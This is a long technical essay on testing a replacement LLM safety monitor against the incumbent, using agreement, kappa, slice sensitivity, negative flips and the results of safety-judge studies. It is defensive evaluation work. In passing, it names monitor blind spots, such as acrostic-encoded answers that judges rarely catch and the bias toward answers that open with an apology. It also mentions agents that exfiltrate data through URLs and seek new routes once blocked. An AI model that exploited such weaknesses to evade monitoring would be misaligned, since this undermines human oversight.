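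The formula comes from trials that randomly assign people to take one of two tests first, then give the other test only to those who test positive. Differences between the two groups can bias the results. In IMPROVE, a cervical screening trial, more women withdrew from the group assigned to have a clinician take the first sample, and those who withdrew may have been at higher risk. Splitting live traffic between two monitors can create the same problem, especially if users can switch back to the old one. Running both monitors on the same recorded cases avoids it.

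An operator who also wants to measure absolute sensitivity has to label a random sample of the cases that both monitors passed. In the worked example, both passed 9,165 cases, including the 15 dangerous ones, so a sample of 1,000 would contain one or two dangerous cases. If it contained two, the 95% confidence interval for the total number of dangerous cases that both monitors passed would run from about 2 to 66, and the incumbent's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 82% to 92%. That range is wide, but it would rule out the possibility that both monitors miss half of all dangerous cases.

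### Who decides that a case is dangerous

A reference label is only as clear as the policy behind it. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) presents C-SafeQA, a set of 37,660 answers that four language models gave to risky prompts, almost all in Chinese. One prompt asked for a translation of a French sentence that praised smoking and dismissed talk of its dangers, and the model translated it faithfully. The reference label is "unsafe" because, under the benchmark's policy, a faithful translation of harmful content is harmful unless the answer clearly puts it in a critical or other safe context. The safety classifier YuFeng-XGuard passed the answer, while another, MD-Judge, flagged it. A translation company would probably want the opposite label, which would make YuFeng-XGuard's verdict the correct one.

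Whether some cases count as dangerous depends on how strict the policy is. ASSEBench, a set of recorded agent sessions, has both strict and lenient human labels, which differ for about 10% of the sessions in its safety portion. An operator has to choose one standard and write it down before anyone starts labeling.

Language models are much cheaper labelers than people, but they may not apply the operator's policy. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found that replacing a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, nearly always from unsafe to safe. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that when the stated definition of safety contradicts a judge's built-in one, the verdicts mostly follow the built-in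 one. The most likely explanation for both results is that a judge can relax a familiar rule more easily than it can adopt an unfamiliar one. An operator with unusual rules should rely on people for the labels.

C-SafeQA uses three models from different developers to label each answer as safe, unsafe or disputed. If all three agree, their label stands, and human experts check 20% of such cases. If two agree and one differs, a fourth model decides and the experts check 40%. If all three differ, the experts check 80%. Three experts label each checked case without seeing one another's answers, and their final decision overrides the models. Because the experts check only 20% of unanimous cases, a mistake that all three models share has an 80% chance of going unchecked.

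The four models that helped label the benchmark are separate from the judges it evaluates, and Yang, Huang and colleagues advise others to keep them separate too. Otherwise a successor may run on the same model that wrote the labels, and its mistakes will count as correct answers.

Only 465 cases, or 1.2% of the total, have a final label of disputed, but 365 of them come from two of the benchmark's 21 ways of disguising a prompt, both of which use encoded text. The benchmark leaves disputed cases out of its sensitivity and false-alarm figures. An operator who does the same removes 10% to 14% of the encoded cases, and the removed cases are surely among the harder ones. It would be better to keep disputed cases as a separate slice and examine how each monitor handles them.

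The choice of labeler can change the final decision. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee) describes a procedure for deciding whether to release an updated language model. A judge labels the old and new versions' answers to a frozen set of prompts, and an exact statistical test on the paired results determines whether to reject the update. Across 120 combinations of 10 model pairs and 12 judges, the test rejected the update in 56. Changing the paired test made little difference, since the alternatives agreed with the original in 95 of 96 comparisons.

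The number of judges whose labels led to a block ranged from 0 of 12 for some model pairs to 11 of 12 for others. Part of that range probably arose because some updates were worse than others. But where 11 judges' labels led to a block, an operator who had picked the twelfth judge would not have blocked the update.

Han and colleagues had five people label 300 cases in a blinded audit to find out which judges to trust. The annotators agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.823 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Their labels showed that some judges were "stable-but-uninformative". A judge that calls everything safe is an extreme example, since its verdicts never change and it never blocks an update.

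### Slices, and how many dangerous cases each one holds

Yang, Huang and colleagues ran seven safety classifiers on the answers to disguised prompts. Qwen3Guard appears twice in the table because it can answer "disputed", which an operator could treat either way:

| Judge | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| WildGuard | 23.1% | 3.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1% | 8.1% |
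| PolyGuard | 43.5% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed treated as safe | 45.4% | 6.8% |
| MD-Judge | 46.8% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed treated as unsafe | 60.2% | 14.9% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.5% | 12.4% |

No judge is best on both measures. The false-alarm rates would probably differ on ordinary traffic, because all the harmless cases in this benchmark are safe answers to risky prompts.

Results differ much more between slices than these totals suggest. Two of the disguises use acrostics, which hide a message in the first characters of successive lines. No judge caught more than 14% of the unsafe answers on one of them, or more than 27% on the other. PolyGuard (a classifier, unrelated to the *Poly-Guard* benchmark) flagged at least 98% of the safe answers to three role-playing disguises, so catching the unsafe ones there doesn't show that it can tell the two apart. A slice needs harmless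 cases as well as dangerous ones to reveal this problem.

The test set should also include slices for different answer styles. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the answers could raise a safety judge's miss rate on harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points.

The operator has to choose the slices of the test set before seeing any results. With 21 disguises and seven categories of harm, there are 147 combinations, and someone who searches them afterwards will almost certainly find one where the successor does badly and another where it does well.

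A slice also needs enough dangerous cases, and the number of prompts doesn't reliably predict how many it will have. C-SafeQA put the same 269 prompts through each acrostic disguise and through one that asks for a particular writing style. One acrostic slice had 976 unsafe answers and the style slice had 105, because the models refused much more often in the style slice.

If the operator in the worked example spread the 500 dangerous cases evenly over ten slices, each would have 50. One changed verdict would then move a slice's sensitivity by 2 percentage points, and a measured sensitivity of 90% would be uncertain by about 8 points either way. The number of dangerous cases a slice needs depends on the non-inferiority margin and the statistical test.

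A random sample may contain too few cases from a rare slice of the data, so the operator may need to add more deliberately. Weng and colleagues wanted to compare clear cases with ambiguous ones, so they took 150 of each from ASSEBench. A random sample of 300 would have contained only about 30 ambiguous cases. After this kind of selection, the results for each slice are still valid, but the overall rate is valid only if the operator weights the slices by their share of real traffic.

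### When the test set is too easy

A test set can be large and well labeled but still useless for comparing monitors if its dangerous cases are all easy to catch. If the 500 dangerous cases in the worked example had all been as obvious as the 390 that Successor A catches, A and the incumbent would both have scored 100%. A would then have passed a test for lost sensitivity, even though it misses 12 more dangerous cases in every hundred than the incumbent does.

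Medical statisticians say that a trial like this lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. Assay sensitivity matters most when the aim is to show that a new treatment is not much worse than the old one, because a trial that can't detect differences will always make the two look similar. Test cases that every monitor catches or every monitor misses don't help distinguish between monitors.

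Only 39 of the 2,152 answers to C-SafeQA's undisguised prompts are unsafe, so a monitor that passed everything would disagree with the reference labels on 1.8% of them. Six of the seven real judges also appear accurate on these prompts. Of their 42 disagreement rates, one for each judge in each of seven categories of harm, 40 were below 8%. On the disguised prompts, all 42 were between 14% and 24%.

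A test set can also be easy because an irrelevant feature reveals the answer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, point out that if most of the safe answers in a set begin with an apology, a judge can score well just by detecting apologies. To test for this, they added an apology to the start of an answer, changed nothing else, and asked judges which version was safer. The correct verdict was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favored the apologetic version by a net 97 percentage points. The 11 models they tested are now old, and a current one may well do better. Whichever model is used, the set should include dangerous answers that open with an apology and harmless ones that don't.

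Alloula and colleagues built a harder set of 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. About half need local knowledge to understand, and every safe prompt closely resembles an unsafe one. The 13 judges averaged an F1 score of 0.68 on this set, so a replacement could score clearly higher or lower. Alloula and colleagues also wrote 194 English prompts about slang and events from after July 2025, too recent for most of the judges to have learned in training. The average F1 score on those was 0.57.

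An operator can check a test set by running a monitor known to be bad on it, such as a much smaller model or the current model with half of its policy deleted. If that monitor passes the acceptance test, the set is too easy.

### What to freeze and what to keep out of prompt tuning

The labeled cases used to choose a prompt for the successor can't also serve as the final test. If ten prompts all have a true sensitivity of 90% and make their mistakes independently, the best of them will score about 96% on average on 50 dangerous cases, through luck alone. Prompts for the same model tend to make similar mistakes, so the inflation is probably smaller in practice, but it always favors the successor. The operator should tune on one set, settle the prompt and threshold, and only then run the test set. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a method for deciding when to accept model updates that uses the same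 separation. The method compares the candidate with a baseline slice by slice on independent data and can fall back to the current model.

The text of the policy also needs to be frozen. Weng and colleagues asked a model to rewrite a safety policy without changing its meaning, and had three people confirm that each rewrite was equivalent. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes that occur when nothing is rewritten. Adding irrelevant details such as version tags and audit timestamps changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts. So if someone tidies up the policy between the incumbent's run and the successor's, the comparison also includes the effect of the new wording.

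Unreadable answers also need a scoring rule set in advance. Gemini 3 Flash often replied to the rewritten policies in a broken format. With those replies excluded, the equivalent rewrites changed 7.6% of its verdicts beyond the baseline. Counting every broken reply as a changed verdict raised that to 26.6%.

A new model version doesn't always require a new threshold. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes a procedure for rechecking a safety judge after its version changes, which keeps the old threshold as long as it still meets the original rule. Choosing a new threshold every time would have moved it for one version because of one or two cases, loosening the safety check even though the judge had not really changed.

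Part of the test set should stay the same for years. These human-labeled anchor cases let an operator compare each new monitor with all the earlier ones, including those that no longer run. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* warns that anchors reveal changes in the judge (here, the monitor) but can't reveal its mistakes on a new agent's output, so each replacement also needs a fresh sample from the current agent. Anchors should also stay private, because a published case may end up in the next model's training data.

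### Running the incumbent against itself

Before comparing the incumbent with anything else, the operator should find out how often it contradicts itself. Weng and colleagues ran each judge three times on the same cases with the same prompt. Three runs make three pairs, and the repeat-run disagreement is the share of pairs in which the two verdicts differ. They used a temperature of 0, the setting that makes a model choose its most probable output at every step, and still found these rates:

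| Safety judge | Repeat-run disagreement |
|---|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% |

Doubling the number of runs to six changed these figures by at most 0.4 points. The rates may be higher than an operator would see on live traffic, because ambiguous cases were heavily overrepresented, but they are roughly in line with other measurements. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found almost no variation in most of their older safety judges but changes of 3.1% to 5.7% in three of them, and *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports 2% to 9% for frontier models.

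Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. One likely cause of the remaining changes is that providers process many customers' requests in the same batch, and the other requests in the batch cause tiny differences in rounding.

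Verdict changes between repeated runs cluster on close calls. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four general-purpose judges ten times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts changed about 5% of the time overall, but about 40% of the time on comparisons where its ten runs did not all agree. A single average can therefore hide a slice where the monitor's verdicts are close to random, so an operator should measure dangerous cases, harmless cases and each slice separately. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs, which the operator has to complete before the provider retires the incumbent's model.

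Suppose the incumbent in the worked example gives split verdicts on 15 of the 500 dangerous cases over three runs. In each split case, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so the repeat-run disagreement is two-thirds of 3%, or 2%. Any two runs will differ on about ten dangerous cases, and in about five of those the first run flags the case and the second passes it. If the second run had come from a new model, those five would have counted as lost catches. Successor B has five lost catches, no more than the incumbent would show when compared with itself. Successor A has 60, far too many for repeat-run disagreement to explain.

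## Raw agreement with the old monitor

The easiest way to compare a successor with the incumbent is to run both on the same cases and count how often they give the same verdict. In the worked example, Successor A disagrees with the incumbent on 100 of the 10,000 cases and Successor B on 300, so their raw agreement rates are 99.0% and 97.0%. An operator who chose by raw agreement would install A, which misses 60 more dangerous cases than the incumbent.

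### Why agreement is attractive

Measuring raw agreement requires no reference labels, so an operator can run the new monitor alongside the old one on a week of live traffic and compare millions of verdicts without paying anyone to read the cases.

High agreement also means that what the operator has built around the old monitor will keep working. Claude Code, for example, hands over to a person after a fixed number of blocks, so a classifier that blocked twice as often would interrupt people more, even if every extra block were justified. A review team that can read 600 flags a day couldn't keep up with a new monitor that raised 1,200. A chart of flags per month stays comparable across the switch only if the new monitor flags roughly the same things.

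Machine-learning engineers call the share of cases on which two versions of a model differ "churn". In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues use the term "unnecessary churn" for improvements and losses that cancel out, and note that such changes make some applications harder to use. Churn also costs money because, according to *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021), comparing two versions in live experiments often means paying people to label the cases on which the versions differ.

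The best argument for agreement is that it limits how much damage a replacement can do. Call the disagreement rate ρ. Since the monitors' errors are identical wherever they agree, the worst possibility is that the successor is wrong on every case where they differ, which gives

|change in overall error rate| ≤ ρ

Replacing the incumbent with Successor A can change the overall error rate by at most 1 percentage point. The actual change is a rise of 0.2 points, from 240 errors to 260.

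### How the bound weakens for rare dangers

Overall error mixes missed dangers with false alarms. An operator who cares about sensitivity has to allow for the possibility that all the disagreements are on dangerous cases. With N cases and a prevalence of π, there are ρN disagreements and πN dangerous cases, so

|change in sensitivity| ≤ ρN / πN = ρ/π

In the worked example, 1% disagreement at 5% prevalence means that sensitivity could fall by up to 20 points, and A's falls by 12. B's sensitivity could fall by up to 60 points, but it rises by 6.

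An operator can tighten this bound without labels, because only loosened verdicts can lower sensitivity. Successor A has 100 loosened verdicts and B has 105, so sensitivity can fall by at most 20 points for A and 21 for B. B's bound is now much lower than 60 points, but the two bounds are still too close to distinguish the successors.

On live traffic, the bound is close to useless. Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is dangerous and the operator wants a guarantee that sensitivity falls by less than 2 points. The disagreement rate would have to be below 0.02 × 0.0001, or 2 in a million. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million cases with no disagreements. An LLM judge would probably fail this test even when compared with its own repeat runs. Weng and colleagues ran five judges repeatedly, and the steadiest had a repeat-run disagreement of 0.7%, which is 3,500 times the limit,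 though their test set was unusually rich in ambiguous cases. The operator also needs labels to estimate the prevalence of dangerous cases, without which the bound can't be calculated.

### A monitor that passes everything

It helps to compare the successors with a monitor that never flags anything:

| | Incumbent | Successor A | Successor B | Passes everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw agreement with incumbent | – | 99.0% | 97.0% | 93.6% |
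| Accuracy | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.3% | 95.0% |
| Cohen's kappa with incumbent | – | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 78% | 96% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.00% | 1.58% | 2.63% | 0% |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference labels. A still scores slightly higher than B, because B catches 90 more dangers but raises 100 more false alarms.

The do-nothing monitor looks even better when dangerous cases are rarer. If 0.1% of cases are dangerous and the monitors otherwise behave as before, it agrees with the incumbent on 97.9% of cases, while B agrees on 97.3%. An operator choosing by raw agreement would therefore switch monitoring off rather than install B. Choosing by accuracy has the same problem, since passing everything would be 99.9% accurate and the incumbent only 98.0%.

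Choosing a judge by raw accuracy can mean choosing the one that misses more violations. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compare two judges on 1,000 cases that include 83 violations. The judge with 90% accuracy missed 36 violations, while the judge with 85% accuracy missed 20. They recommend averaging sensitivity with the share of harmless cases that a judge passes. In the worked example, this average is 88% for A, 94% for the incumbent and 97% for B. Weighting the two rates equally is still a judgment about how much each kind of error matters, and not every operator will share it.

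### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy for agreement that comes merely from both monitors passing nearly everything. It compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

For Successor A, P_e is the agreement we would expect if its verdicts were independent of the incumbent's. The incumbent flags 6.4% of cases and A flags 5.4%, so they would both flag 0.3% and both pass 88.5%, which makes P_e 88.9%. The observed agreement is 99.0%, so kappa is (99.0 − 88.9)/(100 − 88.9), or 0.91. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the do-nothing monitor gets, means no more agreement than chance.

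Kappa is popular in safety work for this reason. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests LLM judges that rate chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. It uses kappa because most of the ratings would be negative.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, show how much correcting for chance can matter. They asked judges whether answers to requests such as financial advice were safe, then repeated the question with the same answers translated into five other languages. Command A's verdicts matched 98.67% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was only 0.09. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts matched less often, 80.04% of the time, but its alpha was higher, at 0.58. GPT-4o mini gave every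 answer the same verdict, so its agreement was 100% and its alpha was undefined.

When flags are very rare, though, kappa depends on a few cases. If two monitors each flag two cases in 1,000, with none in common, they agree on 99.6% of cases and kappa is just below zero. That seems fair, but if they shared one flag, kappa would jump to 0.5. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports near-zero and negative kappas between LLM judges and human annotators, and attributes them largely to the rarity of some violations.

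Kappa also varies with prevalence, so a fixed pass mark such as 0.8 sets a different standard on different test sets. Biswas (2016), in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, calculates kappa between a medical test and the true diagnosis. A test with 90% sensitivity and a 20% false-alarm rate has a kappa of 0.40 when a tenth of patients have the disease and 0.70 when half do.

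The more serious problem for a safety monitor is that kappa doesn't measure the direction of change, because its formula treats the two monitors symmetrically. Replacing the incumbent with Successor A loses 60 catches and the reverse switch would gain 60, but kappa is 0.91 in both cases.

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, weighted each kind of disagreement by how serious it is. This suits scales with several steps, where a change from "high" to "medium" is smaller than a change from "high" to "low". But the usual weights depend only on the distance between two ratings, so an upward change counts the same as a downward one. With just two verdicts there is only one distance, so weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa.

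Cohen allowed different weights for the two directions, so an operator could make a loosened verdict count ten times as much as a new flag. In the worked example this doesn't help, because A stays ahead of B however heavily the operator weights loosened verdicts. Even when only loosened verdicts count, A gets 0.83 and B gets 0.82. The weights apply to all loosened verdicts alike, whether they are lost catches or cleared alarms.

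### When disagreement is an improvement

Raw agreement counts the incumbent's verdicts as correct, so a successor's score drops whenever it corrects one of the incumbent's mistakes. Successor B differs from the incumbent on 300 cases, and 135 of these are corrections. In 35 of them B catches a problem the incumbent missed, and in the other 100 it clears a false alarm. The incumbent is wrong on 2.4% of all cases, so a flawless monitor would agree with it on only 97.6% and score lower than Successor A.

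The same improvement in accuracy can come with very different amounts of disagreement between the old and new models. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of one model with 90% accuracy and another with 91%. They disagree on 1% of cases if the second only fixes errors the first made, and on 19% if they make their errors on entirely different cases.

Regulators of medical tests have long dealt with this problem, since companies often compare a new test with an older, imperfect one. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) discourages relying on overall agreement or kappa alone. In one of its examples, two new tests each agree with the old test on 96.5% of 572 people, but one confirms 97.6% of the old test's positive results and the other only 67.8%.

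When companies have no reliable diagnosis to compare against, the FDA therefore asks them to report agreement on positives and on negatives separately. This is more informative than a single figure, but it would still mislead the operator in the worked example, because A scores higher on both measures. A repeats 84.4% of the incumbent's flags and all of its passes, while B repeats 83.6% of the flags and 97.9% of the passes. As the FDA points out, agreement will be poor if the new test is better than the old one, but it can also be poor because the new test is worse, and statistics alone can't determine which is true.

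### Labeling only the disagreements

Someone has to label the cases on which the monitors differ, and there are usually few enough to make this practical. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a system that tests each new version of a model and measures changes in accuracy by labeling only the cases where the versions differ. In the worked example, 100 labels are enough to find A's 60 lost catches and 40 cleared alarms, and 300 labels cover all of B's changes.

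These labels give the net change in the number of catches, but not the sensitivity of either monitor. Estimating sensitivity by assuming that the monitors are right whenever they agree would put A's at 90% instead of the true 78%, because it would count their shared false alarms as catches and leave out the 50 dangerous cases that both miss. The FDA rejects this practice, known as discrepant resolution, and gives an example in which two tests agree on 211 of 220 people but are both wrong about 7 of those 211.

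Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, fill the gap with earlier measurements instead. Their formula, in the terms used here, is

successor's sensitivity = incumbent's sensitivity + (gained catches − lost catches) / dangerous cases

The incumbent's sensitivity comes from a previous study, and the number of dangerous cases comes from an assumed prevalence. The same approach works for the false-alarm rate. Musgrove and colleagues at the device maker Medtronic used it to replace a model that screens recordings from implanted heart monitors for an irregular rhythm. The old and new models disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labeled only those. The new model's estimated false-alarm rate was 12.5%, close to the 11.1% found when experts labeled every recording in a separate set of 1,372.

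The improvement on the second set was 7.5 points, about half of the 14.8 points that the first analysis implied. Musgrove and colleagues had assumed a false-alarm rate of 27.3% for the old model, but its rate on the second set was 18.6%. The two sets came from different patients, which may explain the gap. An operator would also risk misjudging the improvement by reusing the old monitor's figures after its traffic has changed.

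### A protocol with a guarantee

Balachandran turns the idea of labeling disagreements into a complete procedure. The operator first chooses a tolerance, ε, for how much the average error may rise. Both models then run on live traffic, and the procedure has two stages:

1. Without any labels, the operator keeps a running upper limit on the disagreement rate. If the limit drops below ε, the bound from earlier guarantees that the average error has risen by less than ε, and the update is safe.
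2. If the disagreement rate is too high for that, people label a random sample of the disagreements. The operator keeps a running confidence interval for the change in error, and stops when the whole interval is below ε (safe) or above zero (a regression).

Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, these intervals remain valid however often the operator checks them. Another model can help choose which disagreements to label, and a bad choice may waste labels but doesn't invalidate the intervals. The guarantee holds only if the choice doesn't depend on the true answer, so it fails if the operator labels a case because a user complained about the verdict.

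Balachandran also proves how many labels this takes. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the confidence level, the number grows as ρ²/ε², compared with ρ/ε² for someone who labels traffic without first checking where the models disagree. This is because measuring the change to within ε takes roughly ρ/ε² cases, and only a share ρ of those are disagreements that need labels. Halving ε still quadruples the number of labels. A matching lower bound shows that no procedure can improve on this rate.

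To test the procedure, Balachandran replayed updates to classifiers on data with known labels. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point, 56% of 1,672 audits of benign updates needed no labels. Another 163 had too much disagreement for the first stage and needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labeled all the traffic up to the verdict. The procedure raised an alarm in 651 of 660 runs on updates that increased the error rate by at least 2 points, and in none of the 2,406 runs on updates that did not increase it.

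Most of the benign updates, such as retraining with a different random seed or storing the weights at lower precision, were much smaller changes than installing a new monitor. The typical disagreement rate was 0.05% or less, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 chose different labels for 16.3% of the turns in *MUSE*. An operator who replaces one LLM judge with another will probably need the second stage. The language models in Balachandran's tests were all small classifiers, with at most 1.4 billion parameters. The theory covers a flag-or-pass monitor that people grade against reference labels, but not open-ended answers that another model grades.

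Changing traffic is another problem. When simulated traffic changed in bursts, intervals that should have been wrong at most 5% of the time were wrong 15.9% of the time. Restarting the intervals every 2,000 cases reduced the error rate to 6.5%.

The guarantee's biggest limitation for a safety monitor is that it covers average error. Successor A raises average error by 0.2 points and B by 0.3, so both are within a 1-point tolerance and A looks safer. A stricter tolerance wouldn't reliably fix this, because A's 40 cleared alarms offset most of its 60 lost catches. The theory allows errors to be weighted unequally, so an operator could count only missed dangers and weight each by 1/π, which makes the weighted average equal to the miss rate. But the first-stage bound is then ρ/π again, and almost no replacement will pass without labels.

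### Where to spend the labels

Agreement can still be a secondary goal. If two successors detect danger equally well, the one that changes fewer verdicts will cause less disruption. *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (2016) trained a replacement classifier to make as few errors as possible while being at least as sensitive as the deployed model and keeping its disagreement with that model within a target rate.

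Agreement is mainly useful, though, for choosing which cases to label. Loosened verdicts should come first, because they include all the lost catches. The number of loosened verdicts doesn't distinguish Successor A from Successor B, but if the operator has people label 30 of each one's, picked at random, about 18 of A's will turn out to be lost catches, compared with one or two of B's.

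## Allowing no dangerous verdict to be loosened

Once people have labeled the loosened verdicts, the operator knows how many lost catches each successor has. Under the ban on loosening dangerous verdicts, the operator must reject any successor that has even one. In the worked example, Successor A has 60 lost catches and Successor B has 5, so the operator would have to reject both and keep the incumbent for as long as its provider allows. The ban comes from software engineering, where it works well.

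### From software tests to negative flips

Programmers keep the tests that earlier versions of a program passed and rerun them after every change. If a test that used to pass now fails, the program has regressed. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) explain in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* that one such failure in ordinary software points to a bug, and that engineers rely on these tests especially to keep old bugs from coming back. A programmer can usually find and fix the line that broke the test, but a language model has no such line, and a new prompt or more training that corrects one verdict may change others.

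*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to machine learning. The paper calls a case a negative flip if the old model classified it correctly and the new one gets it wrong, and a positive flip if the reverse happens. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that are negative flips. For a monitor, negative flips include both newly missed dangerous cases and new false alarms.

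In *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) point out that a model with few errors can't have many negative flips, so the rates are hard to compare across models. Their "negative flip impact" is the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) use two scores. Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. Backward error compatibility is the share of the new model's errors that the old model also made.

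Here are all four measures for the worked example, with a fifth that counts only dangerous cases:

| Measure | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Negative flip rate | 0.60% | 1.65% |
| Negative flip impact | 23.1% | 61.1% |
| Backward trust compatibility | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Backward error compatibility | 76.9% | 38.9% |
| Lost catches as a share of the incumbent's catches | 13.3% | 1.1% |

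A looks better than B on all four published measures because they count a new alarm and a lost catch equally, and B has 160 new alarms while A has none. An operator who uses these measures should compute them on dangerous cases alone, as in the last row. Checking the denominator also helps, since some later papers divide negative flips by the old model's correct answers and still call the result the negative flip rate.

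### Why a better model still makes new mistakes

In an example from Cai and colleagues, a new model that is 1 percentage point more accurate may have corrected the old model's errors on 6% of cases and made new errors on 5%. Training reduces the average error but does not determine which cases the remaining errors fall on.

Even chance differences in training produce flips. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier, ResNet-152, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images, so replacing one with the other would produce a negative flip on about 5% of images. Srivastava and colleagues trained logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, twice on the same credit data with different random seeds. The second model misclassified 5.5% of the cases that the first had classified correctly.

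Not all flips are close calls. Ma and colleagues had models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family label online comments as toxic or harmless, a task much like a safety monitor's. They ran the models 20 times on each comment to measure consistency. In 63.8% of the negative flips, the model gave the same answer every time.

Language models show the same pattern. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned successive versions of several models for the same tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy by only 0.17 points, but 10.3% of the answers went from right to wrong. They saw more of these negative flips where accuracy improved less.

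Even a large gain in overall accuracy doesn't prevent a new model from getting wrong some questions that the old one answered correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026) compared five pairs of successive open-weight models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Gemma 2 was 14.2 points more accurate than Gemma 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, but got wrong 217 of the 880 questions that the older model had answered correctly. On grade-school maths problems, Gemma 2 was 35.6 points more accurate but got wrong 32 of the 657 that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly. These models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger ones may well make such errors less often.

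Developers can train a new model to make fewer negative flips. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, penalizes the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, and does so more heavily on training examples the old model got right. When they trained the same image classifier twice, focal distillation cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate by about 0.2 points. Echterhoff and colleagues removed up to 40% of negative flips by training a "compatibility adapter", a small set of extra weights that learns from both the old and the new model.

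None of these methods reduces the negative flip rate to zero. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), one research group first wrote a strict limit on that rate, possibly zero, into the training problem and then relaxed it into a penalty. An operator who prompts a rented model can't use such methods, because they require access to the model's training.

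### Regression suites for language models

Current guidance is close to zero tolerance, but only for small, carefully chosen sets of tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates capability tests, which should start out hard, from regression tests, which an agent should pass nearly 100% of the time. Developers can move a capability test into the regression suite once an agent passes it reliably. Teams can begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. *Continuous evals in ci*, a lesson in Anthropic's training material, adds that the team responsible for a production incident should write a test for it, which then stays in the suite.

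*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) similarly recommends a frozen suite of high-value cases and past failures that runs automatically whenever the provider, model version or prompt changes. The suite is meant to detect breaches such as weakened refusals or new factual errors, so the new answers don't have to match the old ones word for word.

On larger test sets, testers use thresholds to decide what counts as a regression. *Alteron* (2026) presents a tool that compares successive versions of a text classifier and reports a regression when a behavior score falls past a preset limit. In a pilot with three updates, the tool produced 27 reports and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Ma and colleagues found that 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong across updates, and concluded that treating every data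 point as its own regression test would be intractable. They recommend testing slices of the data instead and counting a failure only when a slice's score changes by more than a threshold.

An operator who applies the ban to all 450 of the incumbent's catches is therefore doing something that regression testers of language models mostly avoid, but there is a good argument for it.

### Catches are not interchangeable

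Sensitivity weights every catch equally. Successor B gains 35 catches and loses 5, which gives it a sensitivity of 96%. A successor that caught all 50 of the incumbent's misses but lost 20 of its catches would also have a sensitivity of 96%, with four times as many new misses as B.

How much B's five lost catches matter depends on what they have in common. If they are unrelated commands with odd wording, the loss is probably about as small as it looks. But if all five are attempts to smuggle data out by hiding it in web addresses, B may let that method through nearly every time. The method's share of the test set is a poor guide to how often it will come up, because an attacker repeats what works and an agent that keeps getting blocked elsewhere looks for another route. The 35 gained catches don't help against this method if they all involve deleted files.

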